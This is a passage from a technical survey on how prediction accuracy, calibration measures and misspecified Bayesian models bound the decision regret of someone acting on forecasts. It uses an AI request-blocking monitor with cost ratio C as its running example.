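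The other main theorem concerns polyhedral losses, which are convex and consist of flat pieces. If minimising such a loss leads to the right decisions at all, decision regret is at most a constant times the excess loss.

The hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, is an example. Let the monitor give each request a score u instead of a probability, and let the operator block when u is zero or more. The training loss is

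(C − 1) · max(0, 1 − u) if the request is harmful, and max(0, 1 + u) if it is harmless

For a request with true risk p above 1/C, the best score is 1, which gives an expected hinge loss of 2(1 − p). A score just below zero gives p(C − 1) + (1 − p). The difference is pC − 1, which is the decision regret from allowing the request, and lower scores increase the difference. The same calculation works for needless blocking, so decision regret is never more than the excess hinge loss.

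But the best score under this loss is always 1 or −1, so it shows only whether the risk is above or below 1/C, and an operator with different stakes would need a new monitor. Learning also tends to be slower. Frongillo and Waggoner note that the excess of a polyhedral loss typically falls like 1/√n with n examples, while that of a smooth loss can fall like 1/n. But decision regret scales with the square root of the smooth loss's excess, so both losses give regret of order 1/√n.

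Convex losses can avoid this trade-off, although many researchers believed they could not. For any decision problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a convex, smooth loss for which decision regret is at most a constant times the excess loss.

The loss on scores is built from a convex function of the probabilities, such as negative entropy, minus the lowest expected decision loss achievable at those probabilities. For the monitor, that lowest loss is pC when p is below the threshold 1/C and 1 when p is above it, so the difference has a kink at 1/C. A standard construction turns this difference into a loss on scores. Because of the kink, an interval of scores of length C corresponds to the single probability 1/C.

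Suppose the operator allows requests with scores in the lower half of this interval and blocks those in the upper half. A score that leads to the wrong action is then at least C/2 from the end of the interval where the right scores begin. By the formula, this distance adds at least half the decision regret to the excess loss, so decision regret is at most twice the excess loss. Frongillo and Waggoner's lower bound does not apply because the loss is not curved along the interval.

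Unlike the hinge loss, the new loss also provides probability estimates. Its dependence on C has moved into the training loss, where every harmful request that the operator allows adds at least about C/2. Rare, costly harms are therefore still hard to learn.

If no true risk is close to the threshold, total regret is at most a constant times the excess log loss. In the earlier traffic example, with risks of 0.02 or zero and C = 100, every wrong decision has a regret of 1. Wrongly allowing a request adds at least 0.0039 nats of excess log loss, and wrongly blocking one adds at least 0.010. If total excess log loss is at most 69.3 nats, total regret is therefore at most 17,700, however many requests arrive. Hutter's general bound for the first million requests was 97,100.

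The margin depends on the stakes as well as the traffic. If C were 51, the risky requests would be almost exactly at the threshold. An operator who knows little about the true risks, or whose stakes change, cannot rely on having a margin.

The cases so far have had only two outcomes. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) extends bounds for proper losses to any number of categories and any table of costs for mistaking one category for another. Its example is a medical test in which calling a cancerous tumour benign has a higher cost than calling a benign one cancerous.

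### From good decisions back to predictions

The theorems above show that accurate predictions limit decision regret. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead starts from decisions that are good on average and examines what the agent must be able to predict.

The basic case is a bet on whether an event will happen. Let p be the event's probability and m = |p − ½| its margin, and let w be the probability that the agent bets on the less likely side. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, which gives

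regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

A regret of 0.03 means that the agent makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time if the event has probability 0.8, but allows it to do so 76% of the time if the probability is 0.51. Low regret is therefore evidence about the agent's predictions only when the bets are not close to ties. Nayebi extends this to averages over many situations and bets, showing that an agent with low average regret must usually choose correctly on the bets with a large margin if such bets make up enough of the test.

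Choosing correctly requires much less than knowing the probabilities. An agent that always bets on the more likely side makes the same bet whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on such bets do not determine the agent's predictions in general.

More can be recovered from bets at many thresholds. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, for K evenly spaced values of λ. The share of these choices in which it prefers the event serves as an estimate of p. If the average regret is δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

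2δ + 1/(4K²)

With K = 100 and δ = 0.0005, this is about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. Squared error appears here because the thresholds are evenly spaced and squared loss weights every threshold equally. The result is therefore weak for rare events. Guaranteeing a typical error of one in a million would require an average regret below 5 × 10^-13.

Nayebi also considers agents that act over many steps in a fully observable environment. In each test, the agent first commits to a prediction about whether an action taken n times in a given state will lead to a certain next state at most k times or more than k times. It then makes the n attempts. One can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices over all states, actions and values of k. For n = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.01, the average error is at most about 0.03. The theorem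 requires a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

A related theorem concerns the memory of an agent that can't observe the full state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with large margins. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must treat them alike, so it will do badly on at least one. If such pairs are common enough in the test, an agent with this kind of memory can't achieve low average regret.

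Earlier results by Richens and colleagues required good performance on every goal. Nayebi's theorems require it only on average and also cover agents that choose at random, but they apply only to the distinctions that the tests cover. A monitor that has made good decisions at C = 100 may be unable to tell whether a risk is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, because it allows the request either way.

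## What calibration promises to someone who acts on a forecast

The bounds so far compare the operator with someone who knows the true probabilities. Calibration supports a more modest comparison, with people who see the same forecasts and know nothing else about the requests. It requires no prior and no class of models, only forecasts that match frequencies. (A Bayes mixture can lack this property when the truth is outside its class.)

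### The two guarantees

A user here is anyone who acts on a monitor's forecasts, and several users with different stakes may read the same monitor. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two guarantees of perfect calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that a user who always takes the best response to the forecast has the average loss that the forecasts predict. "No regrets" means that no other fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions would give that user a lower average loss.

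To prove both, sort the requests by forecast. Write ℓ(1, a) for the loss from action a if the request is harmful and ℓ(0, a) if it is harmless. Among requests with a calibrated forecast of q, a fraction q are harmful, so taking action a on all of them has an average loss of

q · ℓ(1, a) + (1 − q) · ℓ(0, a)

The user computes the same number from the forecast, which proves the first guarantee. The best response is the action that minimises this number, so no other single action does better on these requests. A rule that sees only the forecast must treat these requests alike, so it can't beat the best response on any group of requests with the same forecast, or over all requests. This proves the second guarantee.

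With C = 50, for example, the user blocks when the forecast exceeds 2%. If 1,000 requests have a calibrated forecast of 5%, 50 of them are harmful. Blocking them all gives a total loss of 1,000 and allowing them all gives 2,500, which match the losses calculated from the forecast.

The second guarantee also implies calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), proves this with a single decision problem. The user names a number and loses the squared difference between it and the outcome, so the best response to a forecast q is to name q. Let f(q) be the actual frequency of harm among requests with forecast q. Naming f(q) instead of q lowers the average loss by the average of (f(q) − q)². If no remapping helps, this average is zero and the forecasts are calibrated.

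### What a calibrated forecast can leave out

A monitor that gives every request the base rate is calibrated. Suppose that rate is 1% and anyone who looks closely can recognise the harmful requests. With C = 50, someone who relies on the monitor allows everything and loses an average of 0.5 per request, while someone who looks closely blocks only the harmful requests and loses an average of 0.01.

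Both guarantees hold here. The user expected to lose 0.5. With a constant forecast, the only other fixed rule is to block everything, which gives a loss of 1.

We can locate the problem by splitting decision regret against the true probabilities into two parts:

regret = [loss acting on q − loss acting on f(q)] + [loss acting on f(q) − loss acting on p]

The first part is the loss that interpreting the same forecasts better would remove, and calibration makes it zero. The second is the loss from giving the same forecast to requests with different true risks. Calibration doesn't limit this part, which is 0.49 in the example. Excess log loss splits in the same way, into 0 and 0.056 nats per request, so a bound on excess log loss limits both parts.

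### Expected calibration error

Real forecasts are never exactly calibrated. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and frequency:

ECE = E |f(q) − q|

A low ECE protects every user whose losses are bounded, and the comparator is the best remapping of the forecasts. The earlier argument about acting on a wrong forecast works again with f(q) in place of the true probability. If the user's losses have range R, it gives

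regret against the best remapping ≤ 2R · ECE

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve a low ECE without any assumption about where the outcomes come from. The forecaster has to randomise, as expert algorithms do, because an adversary who could predict its forecasts could keep the ECE at one half or more (Hu and Wu, 2024, *Calibration Error for Decision Making*).

Foster and Vohra's method reduces the ECE at a rate of T^(-1/3) over T forecasts. According to Gopalan and Hu's survey, the best known method reduces it only slightly faster, and no method can reduce it faster than about T^(-0.456) in the worst case.

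The ECE is also very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If half of all requests are harmful and the monitor gives each request 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it instead gives 0.501 to the harmful requests and 0.499 to the harmless ones, its ECE jumps to 0.499. The jump makes sense because the tiny difference identifies every harmful request, and a user who knew this could stop making mistakes. But few people would call the second monitor badly miscalibrated.

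Estimating the ECE is difficult when nearly every forecast is different, since each value of f(q) then has to come from one outcome. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version of a known impossibility result. If the possible forecasts include an interval around c, then for any estimator and any sample size there is a data distribution for which the estimator's average is off by at least c(1 − c)/2. For c = ½ this is 0.125. (The result concerns a squared version of the ECE, the average of (f(q) − q)².)

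Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the requests by forecast, multiplying the errors y − q of each pair of neighbours, and averaging the products. Neighbours have almost the same forecast, so their errors tend to have the same sign if forecasts near that value are too high or too low. The average has an expected value of zero only for a calibrated forecaster, and its expected value never exceeds the squared ECE. After a million requests, the guaranteed margin of error is about 0.003 with 95% confidence. Since this is a squared quantity, a typical gap of 0.055 between forecast and frequency could still go unnoticed, which is more than twice the threshold of a monitor set at 2%.

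### Decision calibration

A monitor may also forecast several outcomes at once, such as different types of harm. Calibration then requires each outcome to occur as often as forecast among all cases given the same list of probabilities, and the number of different lists can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) avoids this problem by limiting its guarantee to users who have at most K actions.

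Let y be the real outcome and ŷ a simulated outcome drawn from the forecast. A forecaster is decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(q))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(q))]

for every loss ℓ with K actions and every rule δ that is the best response for some loss with K actions. Users can compute the left-hand side before any outcome is known, so they know what loss to expect. Among the simulated outcomes, the best response for ℓ has the lowest loss by definition. Every rule δ loses just as much on the real outcomes, so the best response is also at least as good as the other rules there. These rules are the comparator, which is narrower than the set of all remappings.

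Decision calibration is much easier to check than full calibration. A user choosing among K actions divides the forecasts into K regions, one for each action. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration holds if, for every such division, the average forecast in each region matches the average outcome. For an approximate version with error ε, the number of samples needed is polynomial in K, 1/ε and the number of outcomes.

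The same paper gives an algorithm for repairing a forecaster. The algorithm finds the division with the largest gaps, shifts the forecasts in each region by the gap there, and repeats. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process stops after at most about K/ε² steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion. Before the repair, the true loss for a hypothetical hospital choosing whether to treat was generally much greater than the predicted loss. Afterwards, the two nearly matched. They also tested 500 randomly generated losses with three actions. The gap between predicted and true loss shrank within about five steps, while accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The method helped less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes.

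The guarantee is an average over patients, so the hospital can rely on it but an individual patient can't. A constant forecast equal to the base rates is also calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues assume a finite list of outcomes. If the outcome is a quantity such as an investor's profit, a risk-averse user's loss is usually not linear in it. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes such losses as linear functions of m features of the outcome, where m can be huge or infinite. It proves that if users take exact best responses, even checking decision calibration requires at least on the order of √m samples.

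The dependence on m disappears if users respond less sharply. Suppose they choose at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−β · predicted loss of the action)

A tiny change in the forecast can reverse an exact best response, but it changes these probabilities only slightly. For such users, Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that checks and repairs a forecaster. The number of samples it needs grows like 1/ε⁴ and also depends on the number of actions, but not on m.

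### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster can score well on one proper loss and still not help some users at all, even compared with a constant forecast. The example uses squared error, but a small change makes it work for log loss too.

Let half of all requests be harmful and let C = 10, so the threshold is 10%. The monitor forecasts a 95% chance of harm for half of the requests, of which 80% are harmful, and 5% for the other half, of which 20% are harmful. Its average log loss is 0.640 nats, compared with 0.693 for a constant forecast of 50%. Someone who acts on the constant forecast blocks everything and loses 1 per request. Someone who acts on the monitor's forecasts blocks the first half, which adds 0.5 to the average loss per request, and allows the second half, which adds 1. The total is 1.5, so the decision loss is 50% higher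 with the monitor even though its log loss is lower.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that every bounded proper loss has a counterexample of this kind, unless it is so flat that it gives all forecasts the same regret. They therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret of any user, relative to someone who acts on the base rate β:

UCal = max over losses ℓ of Σₜ [ℓ(yₜ, a(qₜ)) − ℓ(yₜ, a(β))]

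Here a(q) is the user's best response to q, and the maximum is over all losses within a fixed range. A user who acts on the base rate always takes the same action, so the comparator is the best constant action in hindsight.

This weaker comparator makes the goal easier to reach. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a randomised forecaster with an expected error of order √T over T rounds, even against an adversary. Up to constants, this matches what each user could achieve by running their own learning algorithm on the outcomes. For N outcomes instead of two, they obtain N√T, but this bounds only each user's expected regret, not the expected maximum over users. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) improves the per-user rate to √(NT) and proves that it is optimal.

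A forecaster with no U-calibration error can still be easy to improve. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the outcomes are positive, and the forecaster predicts 75% for these and 25% for the rest. If the positive outcomes are harmful requests and C = 50, the user blocks everything and loses 1 per request. Someone acting on the base rate of 50% would do the same, so there is no regret. Blocking only the requests with a forecast of 75% would halve the loss.

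### Swap regret and calibration decision loss

Swap regret uses a stronger comparator, which may replace each action throughout by another action:

swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ [ℓ(yₜ, aₜ) − ℓ(yₜ, φ(aₜ))]

Here aₜ is the action taken in round t, and φ assigns a replacement to each action. Swap regret is also zero in the last example, because the user blocked every request and the only possible swap, allowing every request, would give an average loss of 25. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes a stronger notion of regret, in which the replacement may depend on the forecast. The replacement can then be to allow when the forecast is 25% and block when it is 75%, even though the user blocked both times.

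Hu and Wu turn the stronger notion into a measure of miscalibration, the calibration decision loss:

CDL = max over ℓ of { E[ℓ(y, a(q))] − min over σ of E[ℓ(y, σ(q))] }

The maximum covers all decision problems with losses between 0 and 1 and any number of actions, and σ can be any rule from forecasts to actions. For two outcomes, the CDL lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

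For a given ECE, the CDL depends on how the forecasts are spread. If forecasts cover the whole range evenly and each is 0.01 too high, the ECE is 0.01 but the CDL is only about 0.0001. A user makes a mistake only when their threshold falls between the forecast and the frequency, which happens in about 1% of cases, and each mistake causes little regret. If every forecast is 0.5 and the frequency is 0.51, the ECE is again 0.01, but a user whose threshold is one half can have a regret of 0.02 every time.

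Hu and Wu use this difference to construct a forecaster whose CDL falls like (log T)/√T against any adversary. No forecaster can reduce the ECE that fast in the worst case. The CDL is at least as large as any user's average swap regret, so the same bound applies to every user's average swap regret, however many actions they have.

With more than two outcomes, the number of actions matters again. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecaster for three outcomes that keeps the total swap regret of every user with k actions to about √(kT), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound was about kT^(5/8).

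The forecasts for which a user takes a given action form a polygon, and that user's swap regret is small if forecasts and outcomes agree on average within each polygon. The forecaster has no access to the users' losses, so it can't compute their polygons. It instead makes forecasts and outcomes agree on average within every triangle, because any user's k polygons can be cut into a number of triangles proportional to k.

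For forecasts with d free dimensions, the bound is about d√(kT), but the forecaster must know a limit on k in advance, and the computation takes far longer. Rivkin and colleagues also show that removing k from such bounds would imply a breakthrough on the ECE, which suggests that removing it would be hard.

### Omniprediction

All the comparators since the constant-forecast example see only the forecasts or the actions. Omniprediction lets the comparator look at the requests themselves. Let 𝒬 be a set of rival predictors. A predictor q is an omnipredictor with error α if, for every loss ℓ in a given family and every rival r in 𝒬,

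E[ℓ(y, a(q))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, a(r))] + α

A single omnipredictor has to do nearly as well as the best rival for each user, and that rival may differ from user to user. A calibrated predictor is an omnipredictor with no error if the only rivals are remappings of its own forecasts. If the rivals include a predictor that recognises harmful requests, a constant forecast no longer qualifies as an omnipredictor unless α is large.

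One can build omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases. The constant forecast of 1% fails if one of the groups contains exactly the recognisable harmful requests, because the frequency of harm in that group is 100%. Gopalan and Hu point out that the available data and computing power limit which groups one can include. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the chosen groups capture the relevant differences.

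### Estimating these errors from data

A user who is offered a monitor with a low CDL cannot, in general, check that claim. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, all the forecasts differ, so a remapping chosen in hindsight can send each one to the outcome that followed. This lowers the average squared error by at least 1/9. The CDL of the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, even though the true CDL is zero.

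Therefore, no measure can both bound the swap regret of every user who takes exact best responses and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated forecaster. Researchers have dealt with this by changing either the comparator or the way users act.

Gopalan and colleagues restrict the comparator to a class of remappings. The number of samples needed to estimate the restricted CDL then depends on the class's VC dimension, d. Here, d is the largest number of forecasts that a user with a fixed threshold could split between two actions in every possible way by choosing different remappings from the class. About d/ε² samples are enough to estimate the restricted CDL to within ε, and at least about √d are necessary.

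For increasing remappings, d is 1, because they can only move the point above which the user acts. For smooth remappings, whose slope never exceeds 1, d is infinite, because they can move neighbouring forecasts slightly above or below the threshold in any pattern, and each move changes an action.

Increasing remappings also allow a simple repair, an old algorithm called pool adjacent violators. It sorts the cases by forecast, merges neighbouring groups whenever the frequency of the outcome falls as the forecast rises, and replaces each forecast with its group's frequency. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is nearly as good for every user as that user's best increasing remapping. The repair can't fix a monitor that gives lower forecasts to riskier requests, because an increasing remapping never reverses the order of the forecasts.

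Smooth calibration error is another measure that can be estimated efficiently. It is

smCE = max over ψ of E[ψ(q) · (y − q)]

where ψ takes values between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. For the monitor that gave 0.501 to harmful requests and 0.499 to harmless ones, the smCE is only 0.0005, because ψ can hardly change between the two forecasts.

But users who take exact best responses can still do badly when the smCE is small. If we switch the two forecasts, so that harmful requests get 0.499, the smCE is still about 0.0005, yet a user who guesses the outcome with the higher forecast probability is always wrong. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues solve this in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) by having users add random noise to the forecast before acting. They compare the user with anyone who adds the same kind of noise to a nearby set of forecasts and remaps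 the result in any way. With a suitable amount of noise, the user's extra loss is at most on the order of √smCE. In the example, the noise mixes the two groups, so the user is right about half the time and the comparator can't do much better.

Bairaktari and colleagues argue that it is better to change how users respond to a forecast, which users can control, than to weaken the comparator. For example, a user can round each forecast before taking the best response. For losses between 0 and 1, the user's full swap regret is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. With about T^(1/3) bins, the error in this ECE on a sample of T calibrated forecasts is of order T^(-1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues also introduce a measure that uses softer binning, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, which bounds full swap regret and has a nearly optimal estimation error.

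### The effect of high stakes

These guarantees assume losses in a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, and like Hutter's bound they must be rescaled for larger losses. For the monitor, the scaling factor is C. When C is one million, an error of 0.001 becomes a bound of 1,000 per decision, although blocking everything would give a loss of only 1.

Losses this large can occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor gives every request a forecast just under one in a million. The ECE is only about 0.001, but the user allows every request and loses 1,000 per request. The excess log loss is 0.0059 nats per request, about 15,000 times the accuracy that the sharp log-loss bound requires at these stakes. A limit of 0.001 on the ECE allows any number of such forecasts, whereas a limit of 69.3 nats on the total excess log loss would allow fewer than 12,000.

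Omniprediction has a similar weakness when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and losses lie between 0 and 1. Always taking the action that is best for harmless requests gives an average loss at most 0.01 higher than that of someone who knows every outcome in advance. The best response to a constant forecast of 1% does at least as well. The constant forecast therefore satisfies omniprediction with an error of 0.01, however good the rivals are.

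The remedies that change how users act also assume that the threshold isn't too small. Let C be one million again:

- *Random choice.* A user who divides all losses by C and chooses with β = 100 allows a request with a risk of 1 in 100,000 almost half the time, because the two scaled losses differ by only 0.000009. Choosing well would require β to be of the order of C or more, and the choice would then be almost as sensitive to the forecast as an exact best response.
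- *Added noise.* If the smCE is one in a million, noise of size √smCE is 0.001, or 1,000 times the threshold. The user would block about half of the requests with forecasts near zero, whether their risk was zero or 1 in 100,000.
- *Rounding.* With a million samples, T^(1/3) gives 100 bins. Rounding down turns every forecast below 1% into zero, so the user allows a request with a risk of 0.9% at an average cost of 9,000.

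The table shows roughly how many rounds or samples it takes for each bound to fall to 1 per decision. It sets unknown constants to 1, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Guarantee | Error after T rounds or samples | C = 50 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | T^(-1/3) | 125,000 | 10^18 |
| U-calibration | T^(-1/2) | 2,500 | 10^12 |
| Calibration decision loss | (ln T) · T^(-1/2) | 420,000 | 10^15 |
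| CDL estimate, increasing remappings only | T^(-1/2) | 2,500 | 10^12 |
| Decision calibration, smoothed responses | T^(-1/4) | 6 million | 10^24 |

The sharp log-loss bound needed 180 million decisions at the higher stakes, although it also assumed that the truth was in the model class.

The numbers in the table are so large partly because each guarantee has to cover every user at once. A user who knows C can instead run an expert algorithm on the decision losses, with two experts, one that always blocks and one that always allows. Rescaling the expert bound that Hutter quotes gives a total regret of at most 1.94C + 3.33√(C · L*), where L* is the total loss of the better expert. Always blocking has a loss of 1 per request, so L* is at most T. If C is one million, the average regret is therefore below 1 after about 15 million rounds, against any adversary. As in U-calibration, regret is measured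 against the best constant action, but this guarantee holds only for that user's stakes.

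## When no model in the class is true

A class of models is misspecified when realizability fails. Almost any class small enough to compute with is misspecified to some degree. Under misspecification, the log-loss guarantee still holds in a weaker form, but the guarantee for decisions can fail entirely.

### What remains of the log-loss bound

A Bayes mixture's log-loss guarantee relative to experts holds for every sequence, so it needs no true model in the class. Averaging it over sequences from the true process gives

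total excess log loss of the mixture ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + total excess log loss of ν

Without a true model, the last term usually grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, even for the best model in the class.

This relative bound still requires ν to have positive prior weight. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, notes that a prior can give every model in a countable class positive weight, for example 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th model. Ryabko also proves that the guarantee can fail for uncountable classes. The counterexample uses binary sequences in which ones have a fixed long-run frequency, say 0.1. Each sequence has its own model, which gives 1 a probability of 0.1 as long as the data match the sequence. After the first mismatch, the model predicts the symbol 2 forever.

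On its own sequence, each model loses about 0.325 nats per outcome. Any Bayes mixture of these models loses at least twice that on average, because it also spreads its prior weight over all the sequences. Yet a forecaster that always assigns probability 0.1 to the outcome 1 does as well as the best model.

### Two wrong models

Suppose requests to the monitor come from two contexts, and the monitor mixes two models. Neither is true.

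| | Forecast in context A (90% of requests) | Forecast in context B (10%) | Excess log loss per request (nats) | Decision regret per request (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0 |

Model 1 is wrong only in context B, where its excess log loss is 0.071 nats per request. Model 2 is wrong only in context A, where its excess is 0.047 nats, but context A has nine times as many requests as context B. Overall, model 1's excess log loss is about one sixth of model 2's.

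The operator's threshold is 1%. Model 2's error is harmless, because the operator blocks at both 0.3 and 0.45. With Model 1's forecast of 0.005, the operator allows everything in context B, at an average loss of 5 per request instead of 1. That adds 0.4 per request overall, so the operator would do better to ignore the monitor and block everything.

If both models start with equal weight, the mixture's first forecast in context B is 2.75%, and the operator correctly blocks. Each request then shifts the log odds towards model 1 by 0.035 nats on average. When the odds reach 8 to 1, typically after about 60 requests, the forecast in context B falls below 1% and the operator starts allowing. After 1,000 requests, the expected log odds are 35 nats, or odds of about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

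Each harmful request in context B shifts the odds tenfold towards model 2, but only one request in 200 is of this kind. Over the same 200 requests, the evidence from context A typically shifts the odds towards model 1 by a factor of almost 5,000. More data therefore strengthen the evidence for the wrong choice. A prior that favoured model 2 by a million to one would only delay the switch to model 1 until about the 450th request.

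Throughout, the mixture's total log loss stays within ln 2 of model 1's, as promised. Over a million requests, its excess log loss is about 7,100 nats and its decision regret about 400,000. The inequalities that turn log loss into decision regret are still true, but they cannot help here. At C = 100, even the sharp bound needs an excess log loss below 0.0039 nats per request to guarantee a regret of at most 1, and the mixture's stays near 0.007. (In models that generate long sequences, such errors can also build up from step to step.)

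Model 1 is better for some users. With C = 2.5, the threshold is 40%, and an operator using model 2 blocks requests in context A, even though allowing them would give an average loss of only 0.75. Model 2's regret is then 0.225 per request, while model 1's is zero. Model 1 has the lower log loss in both cases.

### Beliefs, estimates and actions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists what else can go wrong without realizability. The learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, and its probabilities may be uncalibrated. Its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, its estimates of hidden variables may be bad too, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

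The first two problems arise even with a fair coin. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weight on two models, one giving heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each toss moves the log odds between the models by 0.41 nats, up or down with equal probability. After 10,000 tosses, the log odds are typically about 40 nats from zero, so almost all the weight is on one model. The mixture might forecast about 0.6 for a long time, even though heads comes up half the time, and much later put almost all its weight on the 0.4 model.

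Guarantees are even harder to get for actions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans with a Bayes mixture over all computable environments. Its predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable, but the optimality results for its actions all assume realizability. One result is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, which is close to being the definition of AIXI. Another, for a version that randomises its actions, holds only in the long run and for environments in the class. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also rely on realizability in their work on imitating a demonstrator.

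Demski and Garrabrant see the main difficulty as the fact that a real agent is part of its environment. An exact model of the environment would have to include the agent, and the agent can't hold a complete model of itself and everything else. In games, the assumption that each player's class contains a true model can even be inconsistent. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players can't both predict each other better than chance and both act on their predictions to win.

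### A mixture that never finds the best model

In the two-model example, the mixture finds the model with the lowest log loss, but that model leads to bad decisions. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that Bayesian learning can fail even when one model is best for both log loss and the task.

A classifier is a rule for guessing a label, 0 or 1, for each input. To apply Bayes' rule, we have to turn classifiers into models that give probabilities. A standard way is to assume that each classifier is wrong with some fixed probability, whatever the input. In Grünwald and Langford's example this assumption is false, because some inputs are easier than others.

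The example has one good classifier, with an error rate of, say, 20%, and infinitely many bad ones, each with an error rate of 35%. On the hard 70% of inputs, each bad classifier in effect guesses at random, independently of the others. On the rest, the bad classifiers are always right.

After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard. A given bad classifier has guessed all of these correctly with probability 2^(-0.7m), so one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so probably has a perfect record. If the k-th classifier has a prior weight only slightly below 1/k, the negative logarithm of this lucky classifier's weight is about

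0.7m × ln 2 = 0.485m nats

The good classifier has a large prior weight, but its errors give it a log loss of 0.500m nats. The lucky classifier therefore ends up with more posterior weight, by a margin that grows with m, and it will still be wrong on 35% of new inputs. It will make errors as more data arrives, but by then another classifier further down the list will have made none.

This argument covers learners that pick the single most probable classifier and a common description-length method, which picks the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels. If the best error rate is μ, the error rate of either method can be anything up to half the entropy of μ in bits, which is 36% when μ is 20% and 4% when μ is 1%. For the full Bayes mixture, a variant of the example gives an error rate of up to 25.9% when the best is 20%.

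The relative log-loss bound still holds for the mixture, but it guarantees little about errors. Every mistake adds at least ln 2 nats, and the mixture's long-run log loss is at most about 0.500 nats per example, so its error rate is at most 72%, whereas tossing a coin would give 50%.

The theorem requires the prior weights to fall slowly along the list of classifiers, and the possible gap shrinks if they fall faster. The class must also be extremely rich, with infinite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is finite, the mixture converges to the best classifier. The misspecification, however, can be arbitrarily slight. Grünwald and Langford agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but argue that related problems could occur in more practical settings.

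### Larger classes

One remedy is to enlarge the class until it contains the truth. This is easy in the two-model example, because the truth combines model 1's forecast for context A with model 2's forecast for context B. A class with all four combinations contains the truth, and an equal-weight mixture of them has a total excess log loss of at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

Ryabko recommends this approach in general, even if the class becomes so large that no forecaster can reduce its average excess log loss to zero. Some Bayes mixture then still achieves the best possible worst-case average. This may not be enough for decisions, because a constant excess log loss per forecast can mean a constant regret per decision. Grünwald and Langford add that including every possible classifier and every pattern of noise may require much more data.

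Another idea is to add all weighted averages of the models to the class. Existing theorems suggest that the learner will then converge to the average with the lowest log loss, but Grünwald and Langford show that this average may not have the lowest decision loss.

In one example, three classifiers predict a label. Each time, one of them, chosen at random, is right, and a single coin flip decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier alone has an error rate of one third and a log loss of 0.637 nats. The best average weights them equally and has a lower log loss, 0.549 nats. But when the classifiers disagree, the odd one out is always right, and the average predicts the majority's label. They disagree half the time, so the average has an error rate of one half.

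A mixture over a very large class can sometimes learn part of a pattern even when no model in the class is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) on binary sequences in which every even-numbered bit is the same and the others are arbitrary and may be uncomputable. The simplicity-weighted mixture over all computable processes still learns to predict the even-numbered bits. They left open whether this extends to even-numbered bits that are random with a fixed probability.

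### Training on the decision loss

The two-model problem disappears if we choose the model by the loss of the decisions it leads to. Grünwald and Langford show that the same idea works in their setting. They choose the classifier that minimises

error rate on the sample + √((ln(1/w) + ln m)/(2m))

where w is the classifier's prior weight. The lucky classifier has no errors on the sample, but its tiny prior weight gives it a score of about 0.49. The good classifier's score approaches 0.20. With enough data, this method comes as close as desired to the best error rate in the class, whatever process generates the examples.

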